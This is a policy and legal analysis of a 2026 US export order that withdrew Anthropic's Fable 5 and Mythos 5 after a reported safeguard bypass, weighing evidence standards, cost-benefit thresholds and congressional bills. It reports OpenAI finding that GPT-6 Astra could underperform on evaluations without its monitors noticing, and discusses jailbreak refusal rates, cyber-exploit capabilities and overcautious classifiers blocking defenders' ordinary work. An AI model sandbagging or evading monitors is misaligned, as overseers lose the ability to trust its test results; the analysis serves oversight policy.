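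Even so, the conclusion covers a narrower danger than the one discussed in public. The rule defines a military-intelligence user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed services or national guard, which excludes ordinary ransomware gangs and civilian spy agencies. Amazon's bypass is relevant only as a way for a military agency to get Mythos-level help from Fable 5. It doesn't show that such an agency could get Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplied only to selected partners. A military agency may also gain less from the model than a novice would, though it might still save a lot of time, and no published test measures either effect.

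### The argument that a worldwide ban goes too far

The rule permits a licence requirement for "specific exports" that might reach certain countries' military intelligence, but the letter applied to every foreign person everywhere, including a Canadian engineer in Anthropic's office. thezvi doubts that the rule reaches that far. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Mayer Brown knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on this basis.

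It is also doubtful that using a hosted model counts as an export. A customer in Toronto who asks Fable 5 a question gets an answer, while the model stays on the server. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to this kind of use, which suggests that House members thought existing law didn't cover it.

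The government could reply that a model's answers can transfer its technology. By collecting huge numbers of answers, a rival can train its own model to imitate the original, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review counters that engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country does not cover finished programs.

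Another theory treats some of the models' answers as controlled technology. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which can include equipment and software for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this arguably covers some of what the models produce. But most answers have nothing to do with hacking, so a ban on all foreign use would have to be justified as a preventive measure, on the grounds that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop the dangerous answers. On this theory, the order's legality depends heavily on the disputed evidence about the bypass.

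Export law most clearly covers the model's weights, the parameters that let someone run their own copy. As Rozenshtein notes, a control on weights would hardly affect ordinary users, who never receive them. It would affect foreign employees at Anthropic who handle the weights, perhaps including researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards.

Lutnick may also have wanted the models off the market entirely. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report, based on people familiar with the call, about a conversation on the evening of the order. Amodei said the letter meant that Anthropic couldn't have the model out, and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." If the report is accurate, Lutnick intended the export order to withdraw the model even from Americans, whom export law doesn't cover.

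### The case for deference

The word "diversion" helps the government a good deal, because an item sent to a friendly country can end up in a hostile one. A rule about China can therefore justify requiring licences for shipments elsewhere. This applies especially to a hosted model, which a foreign agency could reach through a reseller or an account opened under a false name in Singapore. BIS could hardly list every such route in advance.

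There was also public evidence, much of it from Anthropic, that the models were dangerous. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the military-intelligence finding a factual basis.

Courts usually defer to officials on such questions. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held that the government need not connect every piece of evidence before judges give weight to its view of a security threat. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) warned for similar reasons against assuming that a court would reject the June order.

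This kind of deference applies to facts and predictions, but in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. A court could therefore accept the government's view of how dangerous Mythos 5 is and still decide that answering a prompt from Toronto isn't an export.

### Getting a court to look at the evidence

Companies usually challenge a federal agency's order under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how agencies make decisions. The agency then has to show that it considered the relevant facts and had a rational explanation for its choice.

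Section 4821(a) of the export statute, reproduced in Justia's *Administrative procedure* (2024), exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. The exceptions concern penalties, so the department would have to hold a formal hearing before fining a company. Anthropic could have got such a hearing by defying the letter, but it would also have risked criminal prosecution.

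In 1991, the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies government procedures, concluded that the exemption in an earlier statute was unnecessary. *Fair Administrative Procedure and Judicial Review in Commerce Department Export Control Proceedings*, which it adopted that year, recommended repeal, with court review designed to place little burden on foreign policy and national security. Congress nevertheless kept the exemption when it wrote the 2018 Act.

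A company can still argue that an agency had no power to act at all. A Chinese textile maker that BIS had put on a trade blacklist argued this in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022) and lost. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the exemption bars ordinary APA claims, and that a company claiming an agency exceeded its powers must show a plain violation of a clear and mandatory statutory prohibition. Anthropic would also have had trouble meeting that standard, because the list of countries that makes the ban look excessive is in a regulation, and the statute doesn't clearly forbid a wider control.

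Constitutional claims are still available, because courts don't treat them as barred unless Congress clearly says so (*Webster v. Doe*, 1988). A customer could argue that the order restricted speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, but it didn't decide whether the export controls on that code were lawful. Whether the same protection covers a model's answers is a newer question.

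Anthropic could also have claimed that the government was punishing it for its views. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026) describes the same claim against the Pentagon, which Anthropic won in August. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that a narrower case about a different rule was still pending in Washington. Under *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), once a company shows that its speech was a motivating factor, the government must prove that it would have acted anyway. For the June order, Anthropic could have cited Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's public celebration of it, and the government could have answered with Amazon's report and the NSA's view of that report. A retaliation claim could have forced officials to produce evidence that the export statute let them withhold, but Anthropic would first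 have needed enough evidence of a hostile motive.

Due process could also apply. In *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014), the appeals court in Washington held that a Chinese-owned company ordered to give up its wind farms should have seen the unclassified evidence against it and had a chance to respond. Anthropic's complaint about "only verbal evidence" is similar. The government would probably reply that nobody has a right to export and that an emergency justified giving Anthropic a hearing afterwards.

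No court ruled on any of these arguments about the June order. The only known lawsuit came from Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that the order went beyond the export statute. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. thezvi thought Anthropic would probably have won if a judge had considered the merits, but that suing would have ended any chance of a quick settlement. Courts may therefore never rule on a short restriction, even if its legal basis is weak.

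### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a less restrictive procedure. Developers may give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners who get it early. The order also calls for a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The order makes participation voluntary and doesn't specify a score at which officials may stop a release.

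A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release of Fable 5. Anthropic had not used the new procedure, which didn't exist yet. The benchmarking process was due only on 31 July, according to thezvi.

On 26 June, a second developer announced a limited launch. Mayer Brown reports that the developer had previewed its models to the government and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group whose names it had shared with officials. The developer called this a short-term step while it and the administration worked out a repeatable process. Anthropic then promised the government earlier access to its models as part of the settlement that ended the June controls.

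These arrangements are hard to call entirely voluntary, because Kessler warned at the July hearing that BIS had tools to use if developers didn't take part. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected at the same hearing that private letters to individual companies were replacing transparent rules for everyone, according to S&P Global. Kessler expected the government to write more rules on model releases. Until it does, a developer who gets a bad result on the benchmark can't know whether the government will request better safeguards or issue an export order.

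The advantage of a classified benchmark is that models can't have learned its answers from public training data. But outsiders can't check it for broken tasks or unfair scoring, so officials should seek further testing before acting on a poor score.

### Evaluation first in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets out a slower process for the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists may alert the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, when it has reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model, particularly after such an alert. The Office can demand technical access, including source code, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation.

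Under Article 93, the Commission may request mitigation measures, such as stronger safeguards, if the evaluation "has given rise to serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". In June, the reports from Amazon and the NSA might have justified starting an evaluation, but the concern needed to request mitigation would have had to come from the evaluation itself.

This wording applies only to mitigation. The next item in the list lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model, subject only to the general condition that a measure be "necessary and appropriate". It mentions neither an evaluation nor a substantiated concern. Taken literally, the Act requires more evidence to demand a better classifier than to remove the whole model. A court would probably not accept that result, because EU law requires authorities to choose the least burdensome measure that works.

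Article 94 also gives developers a right to be heard. Under a rule taken from product safety law, a company has at least ten working days to respond before a decision, unless the matter is too urgent. Ten working days from 12 June would have ended on 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. The Commission could have claimed urgency, but it would then have had to hear the company as soon as possible after the decision.

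The comparison with the US order is imperfect because the Commission's powers under these articles began to apply only in August, and the Act leaves national security to the member states. A European government that feared foreign spies might act under other laws that require less procedure.

### Precaution without conjecture

European courts have ruled on how much evidence a precautionary ban needs. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), Pfizer challenged an EU ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. The EU feared that bacteria would become resistant to it and infect people, but nobody had proved that this happened. The court held that authorities need not wait for conclusive proof, but may not rely on a "purely hypothetical" risk founded on "mere conjecture". The available scientific data must adequately support the concern.

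Pfizer lost, even though the EU's own scientific committee had thought the ban unjustified. The court allowed the EU's ministers to disagree with the committee as long as they gave reasons of comparable scientific quality.

Applied to Fable 5, this test would support the officials' case more than Anthropic wanted, but not as fully as the officials claimed. A reproducible bypass is a fact, and the fear that it leads to more dangerous abilities is more than a guess if testers have tried some of the steps in between. Without such tests, the claim that one harmless result opened up all of Mythos's abilities looks a lot like conjecture. If CAISI did find the safeguards extraordinarily strong, officials who disagreed would also have to give a technical explanation, and a report of a narrow bypass wouldn't be enough.

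### Who has to prove what

In formal APA hearings, 5 U.S.C. § 556 places the burden of proof on the side proposing an order, but the export statute makes that section, among others, inapplicable. In June, the burden in practice fell on Anthropic. The controls stayed until Lutnick was satisfied, and a licence application would probably have started at a disadvantage, since BIS normally reviews applications under the military-intelligence rule with a presumption of denial.

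The question before the government also changed. It issued the order on the claim that the models posed an unacceptable risk, and lifted it after BIS evaluated the diversion risks "now presented" by the models (Lutnick, quoted in Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). The government never published evidence for the original claim, and Anthropic got the restrictions lifted by improving its safeguards.

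Governments have good reasons to make the developer prove that its safeguards work. The developer built the model, profits from it and controls most of the evidence, including usage logs and records of its own tests. If officials had to prove that the safeguards were weak, they might depend on records that only the developer could give them.

A developer can't prove that nobody can bypass a model's safeguards. It can only report that capable people searched for a bypass for a certain time and failed, and a determined official can always ask for another search. If the law required such proof, no developer could comply, and officials could block any model they chose.

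In European medicines law, the burden of proof shifts from the company to the regulator once a drug is approved. A company must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. In *Artegodan v Commission* (2002), a case about appetite suppressants that had been on sale for years, the court held that an authority withdrawing an approved drug must point to new evidence that raises real doubt. The Commission lost its appeal, though on a different ground. By this logic, a government could ask Anthropic to demonstrate its safeguards before launching Fable 5, but would need new evidence to recall the model three days later. Amazon's report was new, but whether it raised enough doubt depends on how much the bypass added to what older models could already do.

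A fair rule for models already on sale would require the government to show the added danger first. CAISI can rerun a test on older models, so this demand is reasonable. The developer would then have to answer with the logs and test results that only it holds, and officials could assume the worst about anything it refused to share. In an emergency, the government could restrict access for a few days on less evidence, but it would have to show the added danger before extending the order.

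### Secret evidence

Some evidence about exploits has to stay secret. Publishing a bypass or an exploit for an unpatched flaw would help attackers, and publishing evidence that a foreign group had used a model might reveal how US intelligence agencies learned of it.

These reasons justify keeping evidence from the public, but rarely justify keeping all of it from the developer. Anthropic needed to know the technique to block it. According to Moussouris, the flaws in Amazon's tests were either already public or planted by the researchers, so showing Anthropic the details would have put no real system at risk. Sharing intelligence about foreign groups is harder to justify, because even a trusted company might leak it.

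American law has dealt with secret evidence before. The earlier export statute let the government present evidence in a closed hearing, but the accused company or its representative had to be present, according to Justia's copy. In *Al Haramain v. Treasury* (2012), a federal appeals court held that the Treasury, which had frozen a charity's assets, should have tried to give the charity more information, for example through an unclassified summary or a lawyer with a security clearance. The EU's top court went further in *Commission v Kadi* (2013). It held that judges may examine evidence in confidence if an authority won't disclose it to the person concerned, but must decide the case without any evidence the authority withholds from them too.

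A lawyer with a clearance can object to an unfair procedure but probably can't tell whether a script takes control of a browser or only crashes it. Telling the difference takes an exploit specialist. Cleared reviewers could read the logs, rerun the technique on isolated machines and compare the result with what older models can produce. They could then publish a short finding on whether the bypass gave users a dangerous ability they couldn't get elsewhere, without describing how the bypass worked.

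CAISI has the right skills, but it is part of the department that issued the order, so its agreement would carry less weight than an outsider's. The government may discount an expert chosen by the developer, as the White House's reaction to Moussouris showed. Each side could name one reviewer from a list Congress approved in advance, and the two could report separately if they disagreed.

The reviewers could test a bypass, but they would have to take an intelligence agency's word about many of its sources. They also couldn't have finished on the afternoon of 12 June, though a week might have been enough for tests as small as Amazon's. The executive branch decides who gets a security clearance, and courts have seldom questioned that power since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). An administration that disliked a reviewer's findings could revoke the reviewer's clearance, so Congress would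 have to protect reviewers from dismissal for the length of a case.

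## Choosing a measure that fits the evidence

The law sets the minimum evidence officials need before they may act. How much evidence they should want depends on how much harm the action would do if the evidence were wrong. A request to retest a model would waste a few days of engineers' time, while an order to shut the model off would hurt everyone who relied on it.

### When a restriction is worth its cost

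Let $p$ be the chance that a model adds serious uplift, $H$ the harm that a particular measure would then prevent, and $C$ the cost of the measure. If the model doesn't add serious uplift, the measure prevents nothing, so its expected benefit is $p \times H$. The public pays $C$ either way. A restriction is therefore worthwhile when

$$p \times H > C, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{C}{H}.$$

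It is easy to overstate $H$ by mistakenly counting attacks that criminals would carry out anyway with another model, or attacks that come after they have found a substitute.

In a hypothetical case, officials are considering two measures against a hosted model that has probability $p$ of being dangerous. Withdrawing the model would prevent 4 billion dollars of harm if it is dangerous, and would cost 1 billion in lost work and unrepaired flaws. Blocking only its exploit writing would prevent 2.8 billion, because some attackers would get past the block, and would cost 0.1 billion. Blocking is better than doing nothing when $p$ exceeds 0.1/2.8, or 3.6%, and withdrawal is better than doing nothing when $p$ exceeds 1/4, or 25%.

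But officials considering withdrawal could block instead. Withdrawal prevents 1.2 more than blocking and costs 0.9 more, so it is the better choice only when $p$ exceeds 0.9/1.2, or 75%.

| Chance of serious uplift | Net benefit of blocking | Net benefit of withdrawal | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −0.04 | −0.92 | Neither |
| 14% | 0.29 | −0.44 | Block |
| 50% | 1.30 | 1.00 | Block |
| 74% | 1.97 | 1.96 | Block, just |
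| 90% | 2.42 | 2.60 | Withdraw |

The 14% is the earlier invented estimate for officials who hear of a minor bypass, and the 74% is the one for officials who hear of a bypass that did something harmful and new. On these numbers, even the second report wouldn't quite justify withdrawal.

The standard of proof should rise with the severity of the measure, because the extra harm a stronger measure prevents must outweigh its extra drawbacks, and a milder measure would usually prevent much of the harm already. Requiring 75% certainty before asking for a better classifier would leave people needlessly exposed, while withdrawing the model at 30% certainty would mean choosing a measure worth 0.20 over one worth 0.74.

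The 75% threshold depends on how well the block works. If the block prevented only half as much harm (1.4), withdrawal would be better above 35%. If it prevented more than 3.1, withdrawal would never be better, even if officials were certain that the model was dangerous. Officials therefore need evidence about the safeguards as well as the model. In June, they doubted that Fable 5's safeguards would hold. If they had good grounds for that doubt, it was a coherent reason to want a stronger measure.

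### When nobody can estimate the harm

Officials will rarely know $H$, but they can calculate how large it must be to justify withdrawal. At $p$ = 14% and $C$ = 1, withdrawal is better than doing nothing only if it would prevent harm of more than 1/0.14, or about 7. They can then ask whether attacks on that scale are plausible, and whether withdrawing this one model would stop them.

A possible catastrophe changes the result a lot. Suppose withdrawal would prevent harm of 1,000 and blocking would prevent 700, at the same costs as before. Withdrawal is then the better choice at any probability above 0.3%. This is the best argument for acting on weak evidence, and I doubt anyone who takes such large estimates of harm seriously can dismiss it.

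This argument would also justify restricting almost any capable model, since a worried official could assign 0.3% to any of them. And a restriction may cause a catastrophe, if defenders would have used the model to find the flaw that later takes down a power grid. A 0.1% chance of a disaster of that size adds 1 to $C$, which doubles it. Officials who rely on a catastrophic $H$ should therefore have to describe specifically how it would happen: who the attackers are, which systems they would attack, which step the model would supply, and why they couldn't get that step elsewhere.

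### What defenders and users lose

The best evidence of what defenders lose when access is restricted comes from Project Glasswing. R&D World (2026), a trade magazine, reports that in the project's first month Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, 400 of them serious, and that its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. About 50 partners flagged more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws.

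Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until somebody fixes it and users install the fix, so the 10,000 findings overstate what defenders had gained. At that rate, the two weeks in June before US organisations began to get Mythos 5 back would have delayed about 4,700 findings. Even this is probably too high, because the easiest flaws tend to be found first and the maintainers already had a backlog. The order also didn't name Mythos Preview, so partners who still had it lost only the difference between the two models. Officials should measure defenders' losses as they measure attackers' uplift, against the next best tool.

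People outside Glasswing lost Fable 5. AI Village, which runs public contests in attacking AI models, argues in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that independent and open-source developers, many of whom are not US citizens, rely on AI coding agents to keep up with new flaws. The group helped draft the open letter against the order, and its statement gives no figures. Nobody seems to have published a count of late repairs or break-ins caused by the models being off.

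The new classifier does smaller but continuing harm, because it adds to the false alarms that Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* described at the launch. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris writes that the coding and debugging requests the classifier now flags are defenders' daily work. She also fears that other American developers will adopt oversensitive filters to avoid a similar order. The loss on each blocked request is the difference in capability between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, which may be small for simple debugging and large for a difficult flaw.

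Because harmful requests are rare, even a classifier with a low error rate can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the classifier wrongly blocks one harmless request in 200, it blocks about 50 harmless requests for every harmful one.

Some of the harm continues after the order is lifted. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, Matthew Ferren, who used to work on cyber strategy at the Defense Department, notes that Canada's prime minister reportedly told other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. A government that has seen its hospitals lose a model overnight may buy from someone else, even after the controls are lifted.

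### Wide access or caution

Ferren thinks the United States has little time to repair its software before China has a model like Mythos, and should put the best tools in the hands of as many defenders as possible, even if some attackers get them too. He compares this to open-source software and bug bounties, which expose flaws but leave everyone safer. He wants the government to pay for defenders' access if AI companies stop subsidising it, and to fund the testing of neglected open-source projects and industrial control systems. He also favours some restrictions, such as tighter controls on chips for China.

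Saxe adds that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their software with AI before they release it. He thinks skilled attackers have less to gain because they could already break into almost any organisation. He also notes that AI has been able to help with scams for years without transforming them. He would make the strongest cyber capabilities widely available in hosted models, where developers can watch for abuse and respond quickly. Ding and Anderson report a case that fits his view of where attackers go instead. CrowdStrike, a security company, found in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

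Having many defenders helps less than Saxe suggests, because an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, and good security at other companies doesn't patch a hospital's old equipment. His evidence about scams also comes mostly from models much weaker than Mythos 5. Officials can add that wrongly restricting access is easier to reverse than wrongly allowing it, since they can restore access after 18 days but can't undo a data theft.

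The administration began with much the same strategy as Ferren's. He cites reports that it changed course after learning that unauthorised people had reached restricted models and that users could sometimes bypass the safeguards on public ones. Both are good reasons to worry, because a head start helps defenders little if attackers have the model too. But shutting off the models also ended that head start.

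The two sides disagree more about the values of $H$ and $C$ than about the rule. Saxe thinks $H$ is small because attackers have substitutes, Ferren thinks $C$ is large, and officials think $H$ is large as long as important systems are unprotected. Wide access with monitoring looks right for finding and repairing flaws, where the benefits to defenders are well documented. The officials' caution is more convincing for working exploits against systems that nobody can repair quickly.

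### From a confidential warning to withdrawal

The mildest measure is to warn the developer in confidence and ask for a retest. This requires only one repeatable result, with the model's version, the requests and the logs. Amazon's report probably met that standard. Developers have an interest in playing down bad news, so officials should set a deadline and test the repair themselves. Anthropic now takes reports of bypasses through a programme on HackerOne and has promised to share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them. If a developer ignores a repeatable report, officials have a reason to impose a stricter measure.

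Officials should know that a behaviour helps attackers at least somewhat more than existing tools do before they ask for a block on it. Otherwise the block would only inconvenience customers. The evidence needn't be strong, since an accurate block does little harm. Someone should check the accuracy by running the old and new classifiers on the same sample of ordinary programming work. Anthropic hasn't published such a comparison for its new classifier.

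Limiting a function to verified users makes sense for dual-use work such as penetration testing. Officials would need good evidence that the ability is dangerous in a stranger's hands, which tests of underlying capability can provide. They would also need evidence that verification keeps strangers out. To get it, testers could apply under false identities and count how many succeed. Verification is hardest on people without a large employer to vouch for them. Moussouris expects that most organisations that need the help will never qualify for Mythos.

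A staged release holds back the whole model, so it needs stronger evidence that the model is much more capable than those already on sale. There should also be reason to think that the first users will fix many vulnerabilities during their head start. That depends on who gets early access, and AI companies may no longer be the ones deciding. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, cites two people who said that officials were choosing which organisations got the newest models. The administration had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official replied that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases. If officials do choose who gets early access, they should publish their criteria, because that access is worth a lot of money.

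The developer of an open-weight model gets only one chance at a staged release. Z.ai used that chance to warn organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing GLM-5.3.

Withdrawal needs the most evidence. Officials should be able to show that ordinary users can get a dangerous ability from the model, that attackers couldn't easily get it elsewhere, and that milder measures have failed or would take too long. In June, the public evidence supported only the claim that milder measures would take too long, since Anthropic didn't announce its new classifier until 30 June.

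### How OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI voluntarily applied several of these measures to GPT-6 Astra and increased them as its evidence improved. Under OpenAI's safety rules, a model reaches the "Critical" level of cyber capability if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction.

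On 7 August, OpenAI said that early test results were strong enough that it couldn't rule out this level. It expanded its testing and paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That is a very low standard of proof, but it was enough here because the measures were temporary and most of the burden fell on OpenAI itself.

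By 1 September, OpenAI had better evidence and put Astra at the Critical level. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model got a perfect score on Lee and Brumley's benchmark. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws in Chrome's engine that had become public between June and August. Astra took control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system.

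These achievements are much closer to real attacks than anything in the descriptions of Amazon's report. But OpenAI's account omits how many attempts the expert-led tests took and how much the experts helped. It also describes only one browser and one operating system, while the definition requires "many" critical systems. OpenAI had mixed incentives, since the label advertises the model but also delayed its release. AISI's December results make OpenAI's judgement easier to believe, because Astra succeeded in every run it completed on AISI's hardened network.

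OpenAI released Astra to general customers on 3 September without its advanced cyber functions. A small group of testers got those functions first, and more defenders were to get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a version that refuses a broader range of requests. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's warning that the safeguards might flag legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious link to security.

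The public evidence that the limits work is weaker than the evidence of the danger. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of bypass tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If tries were independent, an attacker who made eight would get at least one answer about half the time. Real tries aren't independent, and the attacker also has to get past classifiers and account reviews, so the true figure could be much lower. The refusal rate doesn't measure what share of the harm the limits prevent, and governments need to know that share to choose between blocking and withdrawal.

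OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to do badly on an evaluation, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI has found this only when it pushed the model to evade the monitors, but it is another reason to give failures in a test less weight than successes.

### An emergency order that expires

When officials have to act before anyone can run a good test, they could issue an order restricting access that lapses after seven days unless an independent team confirms the finding. The order would name the model, the feared ability and the result that would count as confirmation. The developer would receive the technique behind the finding in confidence on the first day. The team would repeat the technique on the released model, try it on plainly harmful tasks and give the same tasks to older models. If the team confirmed the finding, officials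 could extend the order for a few weeks and hold a hearing.

In the invented case, suppose that harm and cost build up evenly over 100 days and that officials initially put the probability that the model is dangerous at 14%. An open-ended withdrawal loses 0.44 on average. Withdrawing the model for a week, until a perfectly reliable rerun shows whether it is dangerous, gains about 0.36, because officials can then end mistaken orders and keep justified ones. Blocking the function for that week instead would gain slightly more, 0.41, if a suitable classifier were ready. No real rerun is perfectly reliable, so actual gains would be smaller.

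The order takes effect before testing starts, so attackers who depend on the model have to wait even if they move faster than testers. Their speed is an argument for a short order. Suppose that half of the harm would come in the first week, before defenders can react. Withdrawing the model for that week would prevent harm of 2 at a cost of 0.07, which is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 3.5%. Withdrawing it for the other 93 days would also prevent harm of 2 but cost 0.93, which is worthwhile only above 47%. An official who puts the probability at 14% should therefore withdraw the model for a week and restore it if nothing new turns up. On assumptions like these, the order of 12 June may have been reasonable when it was issued but hard to defend by the 20th.

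The testers could also be less skilled than the attackers and fail to confirm a real danger. A narrow block should therefore stay in place after the order lapses, and officials should be free to issue a new order if they get new evidence.

The other objection is that the testers may not be independent. A firm that the developer pays wants to be hired again, and a government laboratory may not want to embarrass its minister. Using two teams, one from outside government, would reduce this risk, especially if officials chose the outside firm by lot and paid it from a levy on all developers. Publishing the number of attempts and successes would also help, since it would show if a team had made little effort. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer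 Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. He is probably right about reviews that rely on intelligence reports, but testers don't need those to rerun a bypass on a public model.

### Proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, comes closest to such an order. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing.

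The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets the standard at "adequate evidence" and gives the developer all the information the Secretary relied on. An order may cover only certain users, uses or channels, and the Secretary must lift any part that is no longer needed. These rules would push officials towards the mildest measure that works.

But the bill doesn't require an independent rerun. The Secretary can issue the first order without a technical assessment and choose the officer who runs the hearing. Until a final order follows, courts can review the first one only on constitutional grounds. Under such an order, the June controls could have lasted their full 18 days without judicial review or an outside test.

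The bill is also unclear about the baseline. It covers help with cyber weapons that is "not publicly available", which seems to let a developer cite what rival models can do. But its exception for public information excludes information from AI models of this kind.

The bill defines acceptable safety for the largest developers by weighing the probability and size of a model's benefits against those of its risks, which is close to comparing $p \times H$ with $C$. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that developers would weigh these themselves before releasing a model, despite their strong incentive to release it. However, the bill requires the largest developers to hire licensed evaluators. An evaluator can lose its licence if it loses its independence or if models it has approved turn out to be unsafe, which would offset some of the pressure to please the client.

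Anthropic circulated its own draft bill in October. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, only a federal judge could suspend a model, at the Commerce Department's request, and only for an imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or severe injuries. Anthropic has an obvious interest in requiring a judge's approval, because it lost its newest product to a letter in June. A judge would still be a useful check on weak evidence, and courts can act within a day if necessary. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. Both bills specify how large the harm must be but are vague about how probable it must be.

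Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced in November, would make developers give the NSA each new covered model before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review it and could take 30 more. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model, which gives officials a reason to test promptly. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading developer's releases at 49 days this year, so a full 60-day review could last longer than the usual gap between releases.

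The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. The bill covers only incidents that happen outside red-teaming and other structured tests (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026), so a finding like Amazon's might not count. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

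None of these proposals had become law by the end of November. Democrats won both houses in that month's elections, but it is unclear what they will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January will have to be reintroduced.
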